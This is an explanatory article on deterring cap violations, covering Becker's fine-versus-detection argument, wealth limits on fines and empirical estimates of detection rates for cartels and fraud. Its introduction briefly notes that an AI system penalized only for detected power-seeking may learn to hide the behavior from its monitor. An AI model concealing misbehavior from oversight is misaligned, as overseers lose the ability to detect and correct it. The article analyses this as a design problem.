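# Deterring cap violations: detection probability, penalty size and violators who cannot pay

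## Caps and the decision to break them

A cap is a limit on how much of something an actor may hold, use or do. Governments cap pollution, fishing and campaign spending, and sports leagues cap what teams pay their players. Exceeding a cap is a violation. A sanction, or penalty, is what an authority takes from the violator as punishment. It can be money, in the case of a fine, or a license, a place in a competition or, for a person, liberty. Deterrence is the effect of the threat of a sanction on the decision whether to comply.

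The threat of a penalty can fail to deter violators who expect to escape notice, who would gain more from the violation than the penalty would take away, or who own so little that a large fine costs them no more than a small one. Anyone who designs a cap therefore has to ask which combinations of detection, penalty and assets make breaking it unprofitable. The same question arises in artificial intelligence, where *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and related work look for ways to build AI agents that do not gather power for themselves. One way is to reduce an agent's reward when its power grows. Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that penalizing only detected misbehavior can train a system to conceal it instead of giving it up, and this argument applies to the reward reduction if it depends on a monitor noticing the behavior.

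### What counts as a violation

Power plants and factories in the European Union's Emissions Trading System must hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026). A plant breaks the cap by emitting more than its permits cover. A fishing quota limits the weight of a species that a boat, a company or a country may catch in a season, and a crew breaks it by catching more. In American football, each National Football League team could commit up to $301.2 million to players in 2026 and had to be under that figure by March 11, according to Associated Press' *NFL salary cap hits new milestone at $301.2 million* (2026).

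The European cap applies to a whole system, and the total number of permits falls each year, at a rate of 4.3% through 2027 and 4.4% from 2028, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The football cap applies to each team separately. For deterrence, the individual limit matters because only an individual actor can decide to exceed a limit. A power plant, for example, can decide whether to emit more than the permits in its own account allow, but it can't decide Europe's total emissions.

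Teams can exceed some caps without breaking a rule, though they may have to pay for doing so. The National Basketball Association has a salary cap of $164.961 million for the 2026–27 season, but teams may exceed it under various exceptions, and Ministry of Sport's *NBA Confirms Salary Cap and Financial Thresholds for 2026-27 Season* (2026) gives a separate, higher level of $200.428 million for the league's luxury tax. A basketball team with a payroll of $180 million may therefore have broken no rule, whereas a football team over its cap on the day of the deadline has broken one.

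A cap also determines when a violator can be punished. The legal economist Steven Shavell classifies legal interventions according to whether they come before an act, after the act, or after the act has done harm. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) gives the example of a rule that hotels must install sprinklers. A hotel that operates without them pays a fine whether or not a fire breaks out. Most caps work in the same way. A boat that lands two tonnes over its quota has broken the rule even if nobody can measure any effect on the fish stock. Authorities have to prove only the excess, not the damage, but they need someone to weigh the catch, meter the chimney or read the players' contracts.

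### The violator's choice

The economic theory of enforcement treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) uses "crime" for violations of every kind, including tax evasion and traffic offenses. In this theory, a person commits an offense if its expected utility (what it is worth on average, allowing for the chance of punishment) exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources for something else. Offenders may have the same motives as people who comply, but their benefits and costs differ.

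In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) use g for the violator's gain, h for the harm to others, f for the fine and w for the violator's wealth. If punishment were certain, a person would commit the violation only when g was larger than f. When punishment is uncertain, g has to exceed the expected penalty, pf, where p is the probability of detection.

The gain is often an avoided expense. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a firm can either haul a pollutant to a disposal site or discharge it, and g is the cost of hauling it. A plant that emits without permits saves the price of the permits, whereas a fishing crew that exceeds its quota has extra fish to sell. Gains vary between actors, so a single penalty will deter some and not others. If the expected penalty is $10,000, a firm that could save $8,000 by violating the cap will comply, but a firm that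 could save $12,000 will not.

Economists disagree about whether the second firm's violation is a failure. Polinsky and Shavell count the violator's gain as part of social welfare, so a violation whose gain exceeds its harm leaves society better off, and a well-chosen fine does not deter it. They note that other writers have questioned whether gains from harmful acts should count at all. Leaving those gains out would justify stronger, possibly complete, deterrence.

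Whether an authority should tolerate some violations of a cap depends partly on whether actors can trade their allowances. If they can, a plant that finds it very expensive to cut emissions can buy permits from one that can cut them cheaply, so there is little reason to tolerate a plant that emits without permits. If a quota can't be traded, this option doesn't exist, and an occasional breach might do more good than harm. In both cases, the authority needs to know at what point a violation stops being profitable.

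### From violation to payment

Penalizing a violation takes four steps. Someone must notice that the limit has been exceeded and attribute the excess to a particular actor. The authority must then prove the case to the standard that a court, regulator or league requires, and collect the penalty.

The detection probability p covers noticing, attributing and proving. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, such as the probability of arrest and then the probability of conviction given arrest. "Conditional" means that each figure applies only to the cases that survived the step before. Suppose that an inspectorate notices 50% of violations, traces 60% of those to a violator, and proves its case against 50% of the violators it has traced. Then

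p = 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15%.

Out of 100 violations, the inspectorate notices 50, traces 30 to a violator and proves 15. The other 85 go unpunished, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

Because p is the product of the probabilities of each step, it cannot be higher than the lowest of them. An inspectorate that noticed every violation but improved nothing else would raise p only from 15% to 30%. Even that assumes the newly noticed violations are as easy to trace and prove as the old ones, and they may well be harder if the violators who used to escape notice were more careful.

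Oil pollution at sea illustrates these steps and how hard they are to quantify. The European Maritime Safety Agency's satellite service, CleanSeaNet, looks for possible spills and the ships that may have caused them. The European Court of Auditors (2025) counted 7,731 alerts from the service in 2022 and 2023. Member states checked 44% of the alerts and confirmed pollution in 7% of the total, or about 540 cases. The authorities then still had to trace the pollution to a ship and take action against it. The auditors cite a European Commission finding that ships that discharge illegally rarely face prosecution or effective penalties.

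The 7% is not an estimate of p, and treating it as one could overstate or understate p. An alert is only a possible spill, because the satellites also pick up algae and ice. A patrol that arrives late may find nothing even where a ship did discharge oil. Satellites also photograph only the areas they pass over, so a discharge elsewhere is not counted. Checking a larger share of alerts does not guarantee confirming pollution in a larger share. Italy checked 88% of its 1,188 alerts and confirmed pollution in 3% of them, while Denmark checked 70% of its 564 and confirmed 30%.

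The missing discharges illustrate a general difficulty in estimating p, which Becker defines as the share of all offenses that end in conviction. The total includes offenses that nobody noticed, so an authority that knows how many violators it has punished usually still has to guess how many there were.

Even when a violation is proven, the violator may not have enough assets to pay the penalty. If a court orders a company that owns $50,000 to pay $1 million, the company will lose at most $50,000. Polinsky and Shavell therefore treat wealth as a ceiling on the fine. They add that collection costs money when a violator resists, and that people and firms can hide assets by hoarding cash, transferring property to relatives or related companies, or moving money offshore. Better inspection solves none of these problems, so a regulator could raise the detection probability p to 100% and still face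 violators who cannot pay, or cannot be made to pay, most of the fine.

### Deterrence and other ways to limit harm

Deterrence is meant to make compliance the better choice for someone who can still break the cap. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behavior depends on the perceived probability and size of a sanction, which may differ from the true ones. If an authority raises the probability of punishment from 10% to 15% and nobody realizes it for a year, the extra enforcement may deter hardly anyone during that year.

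Criminologists also use the term "specific deterrence" for the effect of punishment on the person punished. Nagin warns that the term overstates the effect. A review he wrote with colleagues found that imprisonment, compared with sanctions served outside prison, had either no effect on later offending or a slightly harmful one. "Deterrence" alone refers to the effect of the threat of punishment. If the threat works completely, there are no violations to punish, so a large number of fines can mean either that inspectors are vigilant or that the threat is not working.

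Prevention makes the act impossible, or at least physically difficult. Shavell's examples include a fence around a reservoir and a regulator who locks the doors of a power plant. A league uses prevention if it refuses to register any contract that would take a team over its cap. The authority does not have to catch anyone afterwards, and the method works equally well against rich and poor. But it can be very expensive or intrusive. Shavell observes that the state could prevent bad driving by seating a police officer beside every driver, but fining the drivers whom the police happen to catch is far cheaper. Prevention can also block conduct that would have done no harm, since the state must often act before it knows what a particular person intends.

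Incapacitation removes an actor from a position where it could do harm. Prison is the usual example, but Polinsky and Shavell also mention drivers who lose their licenses and businesses that lose the right to operate in some field. A fishing authority does the same when it withdraws a boat's license, which may also deter other crews. A penalty meant to deter generally has to be larger when detection is less likely, whereas one meant to incapacitate has to last as long as the harm the actor would otherwise do exceeds the cost of keeping it out, regardless of how likely it was to be caught. Incapacitation can also work on people whom no threat would influence, such as those who act in a rage.

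Compensation aims to make good victims' losses. Tort law provides for it by letting injured people sue for damages, but only once harm has occurred. The prospect of paying damages can also deter violations, but a policy can achieve one aim without the other. A fine that goes to the treasury may deter without compensating anyone, while victims can be paid from a public fund at no cost to the violator.

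For many caps, private suits would be a poor substitute for public penalties. Polinsky and Shavell explain that suits by victims work well when victims know who injured them, as they do when a contract is broken. Someone harmed by a warmer climate cannot trace the loss to one plant's unpermitted emissions, and a crew that finds fewer fish this year cannot tell which boat took too many last year. A public authority usually has to detect such violations and identify who committed them, so it must decide how much to spend on finding violators and how heavily to fine those it catches.

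## Becker's argument that rare detection calls for large fines

An authority can deter more violations by catching more violators or by fining them more heavily. The economist Gary Becker began to think about this choice in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral examination and had to decide between a parking lot and an illegal space on the street. Becker (1992) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, that he compared the price of the lot with the likelihood and size of a ticket, then parked on the street and did not get a ticket. As he walked to the examination, he thought that the city had probably done a similar calculation about drivers like him when it decided how often to inspect and how much to fine.

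### A penalty based on harm or on gain

A violator who goes ahead whenever g exceeds pf can face two quite different penalties, depending on what the authority wants.

If the authority wants violators to bear the harm they cause, it sets the expected penalty, pf, equal to the harm, h, so the fine is f = h/p. Suppose that a violation does $6 million of harm and the authority punishes one violation in four. The fine is then $24 million, and a violator pays $6 million on average. A firm that would gain $5 million from violating the cap complies, while a firm that would gain $8 million violates it and expects to be $2 million better off.

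If the authority wants nobody to profit from a violation, it needs pf to be larger than g, so f must be larger than g/p. For the firm that gains $8 million, this means a fine of more than $32 million.

Both formulas multiply by 1/p to make up for the violations that go unpunished. Becker sees this multiplier as the intellectual justification for triple damages in antitrust cases. Tripling is exactly right if one violation in three is punished.

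The multiplier is much older than Becker's work. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offense and must grow as it becomes less certain. Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham with the formula h/p "or its equivalent", although a rule about the offender's profit is closer to g/p. Bentham also proposed that, for habitual offenses such as counterfeiting, the punishment should cover the profit of earlier offenses the offender had probably committed undetected. If the authorities catch a counterfeiter on one job in ten, the punishment has to outweigh the profit of all ten jobs, so the multiplier is again 10.

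A fine of h/p in effect sells permission to exceed the cap at a price equal to the harm. This can be an advantage when nobody is sure whether the conduct is harmful on balance, because the authority does not have to settle that question first. Becker applies the idea to agreements that restrain trade. If the harm from such agreements always exceeds the gain, fines based on harm will stop them all. If some are beneficial overall, as critics like the economist Joseph Schumpeter believed, those will continue and the participants will compensate everyone else.

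An absolute cap, which nobody may exceed at any price, needs a penalty above g/p. A harm-based fine will enforce such a cap only if a violation does more harm than anyone could gain from it, which is doubtful for many caps. If one boat catches two tonnes of fish over its quota, the damage may be too small to measure, but the crew gains the market price of the fish. A fine of h/p could leave the violation profitable for every boat in the fleet, even though the stock survives only if nearly all of them keep to their quotas.

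The two formulas also differ in the effect of setting the fine too high. A fine above h/p deters some violations that would have done more good than harm. Under an absolute cap there are no such violations to protect, so g/p is a minimum that the authority can safely exceed, at least in the simple model. However, the authority has to estimate the gain, which the violator usually knows better. Where gains vary, it has to use the largest gain among the actors it wants to deter.

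A firm that would gain $10 million by exceeding a cap breaks even on average if the fine is g/p, the gain divided by the probability of detection. A fine slightly above that amount makes violation unprofitable.

| Detection probability | Break-even fine | Firm's result if it escapes | Firm's result if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | +$10 million | −$10 million |
| 10% | $100 million | +$10 million | −$90 million |
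| 1% | $1 billion | +$10 million | −$990 million |

At a detection probability of 10%, for example, the firm gains $10 million from each of nine violations out of ten, or $90 million in total, and loses $90 million on the tenth.

These amounts cover everything the firm loses when the authority punishes it, including any gain it has to hand back. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, give the example of a firm that emits more than the legal limit and, if the regulator catches it, pays both the cost it avoided and a fine. With p at 10%, the $100 million would consist of $10 million in returned gain and a $90 million fine. Taking back the gain alone would do very little to deter violations, because a firm that was caught would end up where it would have been had it complied, and any chance of escape would make the violation worth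 trying.

### Why rare detection looks cheaper

All three rows of the table deter the firm equally if it cares only about averages, but they cost the authority different amounts.

Becker points out that an authority that cared about nothing but deterrence could raise p almost to 100%, set f above the gain and reduce violations nearly at will. The obstacle is the expense of catching people. American governments spent more than $3 billion on police, prosecution and courts in 1965, and for seven major felonies the spending averaged about $500 per reported offense and $2,000 per arrest. Becker therefore looks for the policy that minimizes the total loss to society, which he writes as

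L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

Here O is the number of offenses and D is the damage they do minus the offenders' gains. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with p. The last term is the cost of carrying out punishments. For a fine, b is about zero, because the public receives what the offender loses. For prison, b is greater than 1, because society bears the prisoner's loss and pays for guards and buildings.

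Suppose that the number of offenses depends only on the product pf. If the authority halves p and doubles f, the product stays the same, and so do the number of offenses, the damage and the cost of punishment. Only C changes, and it falls. The authority can repeat this step, and the loss keeps shrinking as p approaches zero and f grows.

In the running example, suppose that an inspectorate would have to spend $5 million a year to catch half of all violators, $1 million to catch a tenth and $100,000 to catch one in a hundred. Fines just above $20 million, $100 million and $1 billion, respectively, would keep the firm in compliance. Choosing the 1% detection rate and the billion-dollar fine over the 50% rate and the $20 million fine would save the authority $4.9 million a year, and nobody would pay the fine as long as the firm complied.

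Dhami and al-Nowaihi call this result the Becker proposition and cite the economist Kolm's summary, "hang offenders with probability zero". They add that if punishment has no upper limit and offenders do not enjoy risk, the threat of punishment will deter crime completely, however small the probability of conviction.

Becker did not recommend going that far, but he thought the logic helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish convicted criminals severely while catching few of them. He suggested that a cut in policing visibly saves money, whereas heavier punishment for the few who are convicted appears to cost nothing. Governments may then come under steady pressure to spend little on police and compensate with harsh sentences.

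Becker also qualifies Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe where it is less certain. The rule holds if p is fixed, as it might be for an inspectorate with a set budget. If the authority chooses both p and f, the two will often rise or fall together, because a more harmful offense can justify both more policing and a heavier punishment. In Becker's figures for the United States in 1960, the more serious of seven felonies generally had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms.

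### The largest fine a violator can pay

Becker's argument has no natural stopping point, since a fine can always be larger on paper. Polinsky and Shavell supply one by limiting the fine to the violator's wealth, w, which they assume to be the same for everyone. In their model, the authority spends an amount e on enforcement, and p rises with e, but by less and less for each extra dollar. People differ in how much they would gain from the violation, and z(g) describes how common each level of gain is. Social welfare is

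W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − e,

where the integral runs over all gains larger than pf. In words, welfare is the gains of everyone who violates, minus the harm they do, minus the cost of enforcement. The fine itself does not appear, because it only moves money from one pocket to another.

If e and therefore p are fixed, the best fine is h/p, provided that violators can pay it. If the authority can choose both e and f, the best fine is w, the violator's entire wealth. With any smaller fine, the authority could increase welfare by raising the fine a little and cutting e just enough to leave pf unchanged. Everyone would behave as before, so the first part of the formula would stay the same, but the authority would spend less.

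For instance, if the firm in the running example owns $200 million, a $100 million fine with a 10% chance of detection wastes money, because a $200 million fine with a 5% chance has the same expected cost to the firm and requires fewer inspectors. Lowering the chance below 5% would weaken deterrence, because the firm could not pay a larger fine to make up for it.

Polinsky and Shavell credit Becker with the general point but note that he did not formally consider limits on fines. Carr-Hill and Stern, and also Polinsky and Shavell, observed in 1979 that his argument implies setting the fine at its upper limit. Many economists have since found that conclusion unrealistic and looked for what the argument leaves out.

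The same model has a less obvious implication, which is that the authority should let some harmful violations happen. With the fine at w, the best level of spending satisfies

[h − p(e)w] × dZ(p(e)w)/de = 1.

Z(p(e)w) is the share of people whose gain is below the expected fine and who therefore comply. The left side is the benefit of spending one more dollar on enforcement, which is the number of extra people it deters multiplied by the net harm each would have done. The right side is the dollar spent. Since extra spending deters more people, the equation can hold only if h − pw is positive, so the expected fine pw must be smaller than the harm h.

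Suppose that a violation does $12 million of harm and that every firm owns $200 million, all of which the fine takes. A detection probability of 6% would make the expected fine equal to the harm. If the authority lowers the probability to 5.9%, the expected fine falls to $11.8 million, and firms that gain between $11.8 million and $12 million from a violation start to violate the cap. Each of these violations leaves society at most $200,000 worse off, because the firm gains nearly as much as others lose. Even the first small reduction in detection, however, brings its full saving on inspectors. Some reduction below 6% is therefore worthwhile, and how far to go depends on how much money it saves.

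This reasoning counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society. Under an absolute cap, the gain does not count, so each additional violation costs the full $12 million and there is much less reason to tolerate it. The authority may still stop short of complete deterrence if catching the last few violators is extremely expensive. The proof that the fine should equal w still holds, because it changes only what the authority spends, not how anyone behaves.

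By the model's standards, many actual fines are far too small. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American income tax. In 1995 the tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty for wrongful underpayment was 20% of the missing tax. Someone who underpaid by a dollar would therefore pay about two cents on average (0.017 × $1.20). To remove the profit through audits alone, the total payment would have to be about $59 for each dollar evaded. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that in many areas the authorities could maintain current deterrence by doubling fines and inspecting less, and that they should probably aim for more deterrence as well.

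### How attitudes to risk change the result

Becker's argument for raising f when p falls requires violators to be risk neutral, meaning they care about the average outcome and not about how widely the possible outcomes vary. The three fines in the running example all cost the firm $10 million on average, but the standard deviation of the penalty, which measures its spread around that average, is $10 million when p is 50% and almost $100 million when p is 1%.

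A 1% chance of losing $1 billion deters a risk-averse firm more than a 50% chance of losing $20 million, although the expected loss is $10 million in both cases. A risk-preferring firm would rather take the 1% chance. For that firm, a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine is not enough to deter a violation that would gain it $10 million.

Becker uses this difference to infer offenders' attitudes from their behavior. He writes the expected utility of an offense as

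EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the offender's income, including the gain from the offense, and U is the utility of that income. A 1% increase in p reduces expected utility in proportion to p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. A 1% increase in f reduces it in proportion to pfU′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar. The increase in p therefore has the larger effect if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]/f > U′(Y − f).

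The left side is the average value of the dollars the fine takes away, and the right side is the value of a dollar to the offender after paying the fine. The average is higher if extra dollars become more valuable as a person gets richer, which is how economists define a preference for risk. If extra dollars become less valuable, the person is risk averse and responds more to f.

When Becker wrote, people with experience of the courts commonly said that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. Early statistical studies by Smigel and Ehrlich, covering seven felonies across American states, also found that offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction, p, than to the severity of punishment, f. Becker concludes that offenders prefer risk, at least within the range of punishments they faced. He adds that crime then "does not pay" at the margin: offenders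 earn less on average than they could in safer legal work.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion about offenders assumes that they know p and f and weigh them as the formula describes. Offenders may respond weakly to longer sentences for reasons other than a taste for gambling. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who discount the future care more about the first years of a prison sentence than about later ones, so doubling the sentence less than doubles its weight in their minds. The stigma of prison can have a similar effect, since much of it may come with even a short stay. Neither explanation carries over neatly to a firm that faces a fine.

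If violators respond more strongly to p than to f, for whatever reason, the case for rare detection is weaker. Halving p and doubling f would then lead to more violations, and the added damage could exceed the savings on police. Becker qualified his position in his Nobel lecture, saying that the state should weigh the savings from catching fewer offenders against risk-preferring criminals' preference for less certain punishment. He added that it should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

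A rare but very large fine is an even stronger deterrent when violators are risk averse. Becker sees this as another reason to bring the probability of detection, p, close to zero. Polinsky and Shavell disagree, because they count violators' anxiety about a small chance of ruin as a harm to society. As the fine rises, p can fall more than proportionally without weakening deterrence, so the government collects less from fines and has to raise taxes. If violators are sufficiently risk averse, the lost revenue can exceed the saving on enforcement, and the best fine is then below the violator's wealth, w.

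Their objection is weaker when everyone can comply and does. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a fine applies only to people who fall short of a clear standard, and the authority makes no mistakes, people meet the standard and bear no risk, so the largest possible fine is again best. Similarly, under a well-enforced absolute cap, the fine deters firms from approaching the limit, and those that stay below it risk a fine only if the authority can wrongly accuse them.

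Since Becker wrote, psychologists and economists have found much evidence that people do not follow expected utility theory. People do not weight outcomes in strict proportion to probability, and they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Dhami and al-Nowaihi rebuilt the model with two theories that allow for this behavior, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, and found that the Becker proposition still held. This suggests that replacing expected utility is not enough by itself to overturn the case for rare, severe punishment. However, their model allows fines of unlimited size, which no real violator could pay.

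### What the argument assumes

The step from a low probability of detection to a very large fine depends on five premises.

1. Violators are neutral to risk. If they prefer risk, a rare large fine deters them less than a frequent small one with the same average. If they are averse to risk, it deters them more, but the risk they bear may itself be a cost that the authority should count.

2. The authority and the violators know p. When violators are poorly informed, Polinsky and Shavell put the perceived values of p and f into the formula for the best fine. Errors also matter more when p is low. If the authority thinks that p is 50% and it is really 49.5%, the break-even fine in the running example rises from $20 million to $20.2 million. If the authority thinks that p is 1% and it is really 0.5%, the fine has to be $2 billion instead of $1 billion.

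3. Fines cost nothing to impose. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, drop this premise and find that the harm-based fine becomes h/p + k, where k is the cost of imposing a fine on one violator. If pollution does $10,000 of harm, p is 50% and k is $3,000, the best fine is $23,000. The cost of routine monitoring, such as testing the water in a lake, does not enter the formula directly, because the authority pays it whether or not anyone pollutes. If k itself grows with the fine, for instance because violators fight harder against large fines, the best fine is lower than h/p + k. The break-even fine g/p does not change in either case, since it is the authority that pays k.

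4. A larger fine does not reduce p. Becker acknowledges that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and Polinsky and Shavell add that violators will presumably do more to avoid detection. A higher fine deters more only if the product pf still rises, so doubling the fine helps only if p falls by less than half. If the authority doubles a fine from $100 million to $200 million and p drops from 10% to 4% as a result, the expected penalty falls from $10 million to $8 million, and the firm that was breaking even now has a reason to exceed the cap.

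5. Violators can pay. No fine can take more than w, so the largest possible expected penalty is pw, and a violation stays profitable whenever g is larger than that. If the firm in the running example owns only $50 million, the authority has to catch more than 20% of violations to deter it, however large a fine the law allows.

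## How likely detection is, and whether it deters more than severity

An authority that wants to set a fine of h/p or g/p must estimate p, but its records cover only the violations it caught. Economists have studied this problem most for corporate fraud and for cartels, which are groups of competitors who secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Offenders hide both much as a crew hides fish caught over its quota, so the same methods and errors apply to cap violations.

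### Estimating the violations nobody saw

The oldest method estimates the chance of detection from how long cartels last. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard applied it in 1991 to 184 convictions for price fixing in the United States. If the authorities catch cartels quickly, their files will contain many short cartels and few long ones. Bryant and Eckard assumed that a cartel's chance of ending in a given year does not depend on its age. The average lifetime is then the inverse of that yearly chance, so a chance of 15% corresponds to an average of 6.7 years (1/0.15). From the recorded durations, they estimated the chance of being caught at 13% to 17% a year.

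Emmanuel Combe and colleagues repeated the exercise for the European Union in 2008, and García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín did so for Spain in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (2019). Galano and García Oré produced the first estimate for Peru in *Probability of Cartel Detection* (2026).

| Cartels in the sample | Period | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 184 US convictions | 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
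| 86 European Commission convictions | 1969–2007 | about 13% |
| Cartels detected in Spain | 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| 44 cartels punished in Peru | 1992–2024 | 25% (18–31%) |

The Peruvian figure is high because the cartels were short-lived. About half lasted no more than two years, and the average was 3.5 years. When Galano and García Oré split the sample by the law in force, they estimated an annual chance of detection of 61.3% under the older law and 17.3% under the law that replaced it in 2008. They warn against reading this as a decline in enforcement, because the model gives a high chance of detection for any group of short-lived cartels. The recorded durations also cover only the period for which the authority had evidence, so the estimate is too high if the cartels began earlier.

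Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, found a more basic problem. Cartels can end without being discovered, for instance because a member undercuts the others or the market changes. If k is the yearly chance of collapse and q the yearly chance of discovery, the chance of surviving a year is

s = (1 − k)(1 − q).

The durations give s but not k or q. If a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one, the authority eventually discovers a share q/(1 − s) of all cartels. With s at 85%, the following combinations all fit the same records.

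| Chance of discovery per year (q) | Chance of collapse per year (k) | Share ever discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% |

The usual figure of 15% is therefore an upper bound on the yearly chance of discovery, not a measure of how many cartels escape detection. Harrington and Wei list several works that misread it, including an earlier article by Harrington himself. A brief to an American appeals court cited the duration studies as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, but that share cannot be estimated from those studies.

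### The bias of samples that contain only caught violators

Caught cartels would still be a fair sample of all cartels if every cartel had the same chances of collapse and discovery. In practice, some are more careful than others. Suppose that 200 cartels form, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in any year. Half are careless and have a 20% yearly chance of discovery, and half are careful and have a 2% chance. The authority will eventually find about 71 of the careless cartels and 17 of the careful ones. The average yearly chance of discovery is about 16.5% among the cartels it finds but only 11% among all 200.

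Differences in stability bias the records of caught cartels in the opposite direction. A fragile cartel may collapse before anyone notices it, so caught cartels tend to be more durable than the rest. Economists had disagreed about which bias was larger. In Harrington and Wei's simulations, the average duration of caught cartels was usually within 20% of the average for all cartels, though the error reached 34% when cartels varied greatly in stability and the authority rarely discovered them. After correcting for the bias in American data, they estimated that a cartel had a 17% chance of ending each year, through collapse or discovery. The bias in measured durations is fairly modest compared with the uncertainty about how many of those endings were discoveries.

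The total harm from violations is also hard to estimate from caught cases. Davies and Ormosi (2014), in *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement*, explain that an authority that finds one cartel in six can multiply the harm it has found by six only if a cartel's chance of being deterred or detected does not depend on how much harm it does. They used a database of 1,504 estimates of how much cartels overcharged, including 359 from places and periods where cartels were legal and the law therefore deterred nobody. On their cautious assumptions, undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm, so authorities find at most a third of the harm that cartels do. Deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection removes, an effect that an authority will miss if it counts only its convictions.

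### Counting repeat offenders

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch 100, mark them and put them back. If a second catch of 50 contains 10 marked fish, about a fifth of all the fish are marked, so the lake holds around 500 and the first catch took 20% of them. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more elaborate version of this method, called capture-recapture, to 492 firms that the European Commission had caught in cartels between 1984 and 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders.

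The method records each firm's history as a string of ones and zeros. A firm caught in the first and third of four years has the history 1, 0, 1, 0. Let p be the chance of capture in a year and φ the chance that a firm is still available to be caught the next year. If both are constant, the probability of that history after the first capture is

φ(1 − p) × φp × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − p)].

The firm remained available in the second year but escaped, then remained available and was caught in the third. The bracket covers both possible explanations for the final zero, that the firm was no longer available or that it was available and escaped again. The estimates of φ and p are the values that make all the observed histories together most likely. Ormosi let p vary from year to year, which the duration method does not allow.

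The estimated chance of being caught for price fixing was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. A firm had a 29% chance of remaining available to be caught again in the year after it was caught, compared with 88% in other years. This could mean that many firms gave up price fixing after being caught, but firms that went out of business or became better at hiding would look the same in the data.

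Ormosi treats his figures as an upper limit because uncaught firms are probably harder to catch than those in the sample. He says in his abstract that fewer than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, but his estimates are yearly chances for individual firms, so a cartel that lasts several years faces that chance more than once. García-Verdugo and colleagues report a further objection from another group of economists, that the method assumes firms do not leave a cartel temporarily, although they may move in and out.

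### When Arthur Andersen collapsed

A better estimate would compare normal enforcement with a period when someone looked almost everywhere for violations. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came close to creating such a period. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and about a fifth of large American public companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the books carefully, while journalists and investors were looking for similar scandals.

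In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients could not have deterred these frauds, because they were already under way when it began.

If the two groups had committed fraud equally often, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then

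normal detection rate = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at Andersen clients.

For example, if fraud came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be one-third. The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 for securities fraud found by auditors to 0.52 for cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which combines auditor-detected fraud with corrections to company accounts. New auditors were particularly likely to uncover both.

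The first assumption looks reasonable. Andersen clients had shown no more signs of fraud than other companies in 1998–2000, and the difference between the groups largely disappeared in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had passed. The second assumption is less likely to hold exactly, but one-third is again an upper limit, because any frauds the new scrutiny missed would lower the normal detection rate. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of all frauds at these companies, the normal rate would be 0.33 × 0.80, or about 26%.

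Dyck and colleagues combine the detection rate with the number of known cases to estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since the cases settled before any court had ruled on intent. The estimate also rests on few events, with only 21 frauds in the auditor-detected group. Even so, this method is more informative about undetected violations than the duration method, because its comparison group includes offenses that would normally have stayed hidden.

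### Yearly and lifetime probabilities

The one-third figure for corporate fraud is the share of frauds that come to light under normal scrutiny, while the 15% figure for cartels is an upper bound on the chance of detection in a given year. Confusing the two can make a fine several times too large or too small.

Suppose a cartel runs for six years with a 15% chance of being caught each year. Its chance of escaping throughout is 0.85⁶, or 38%, so its chance of being caught at some point is 62%. The multiplier is 1/0.62, or 1.6, if the fine is based on all six years of gain, and 1/0.15, or 6.7, if it is based on a single year's gain.

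With a gain of $1 million a year, the first calculation gives a fine of $9.6 million and the second gives $6.7 million. The first is higher because it assumes that the cartel collects all six years of gain even if it is caught in the second. If being caught puts an end to the cartel, the expected gain is

1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … + 0.85⁵ = $4.15 million,

and dividing that by 0.62 also gives $6.7 million. The one-year formula is the one that García-Verdugo and colleagues cite for a fine large enough to make a cartel member want to leave. The six-year formula is appropriate if the violation runs its full course before anyone can prove it, as might happen when an inspector audits catch records only at the end of a license period.

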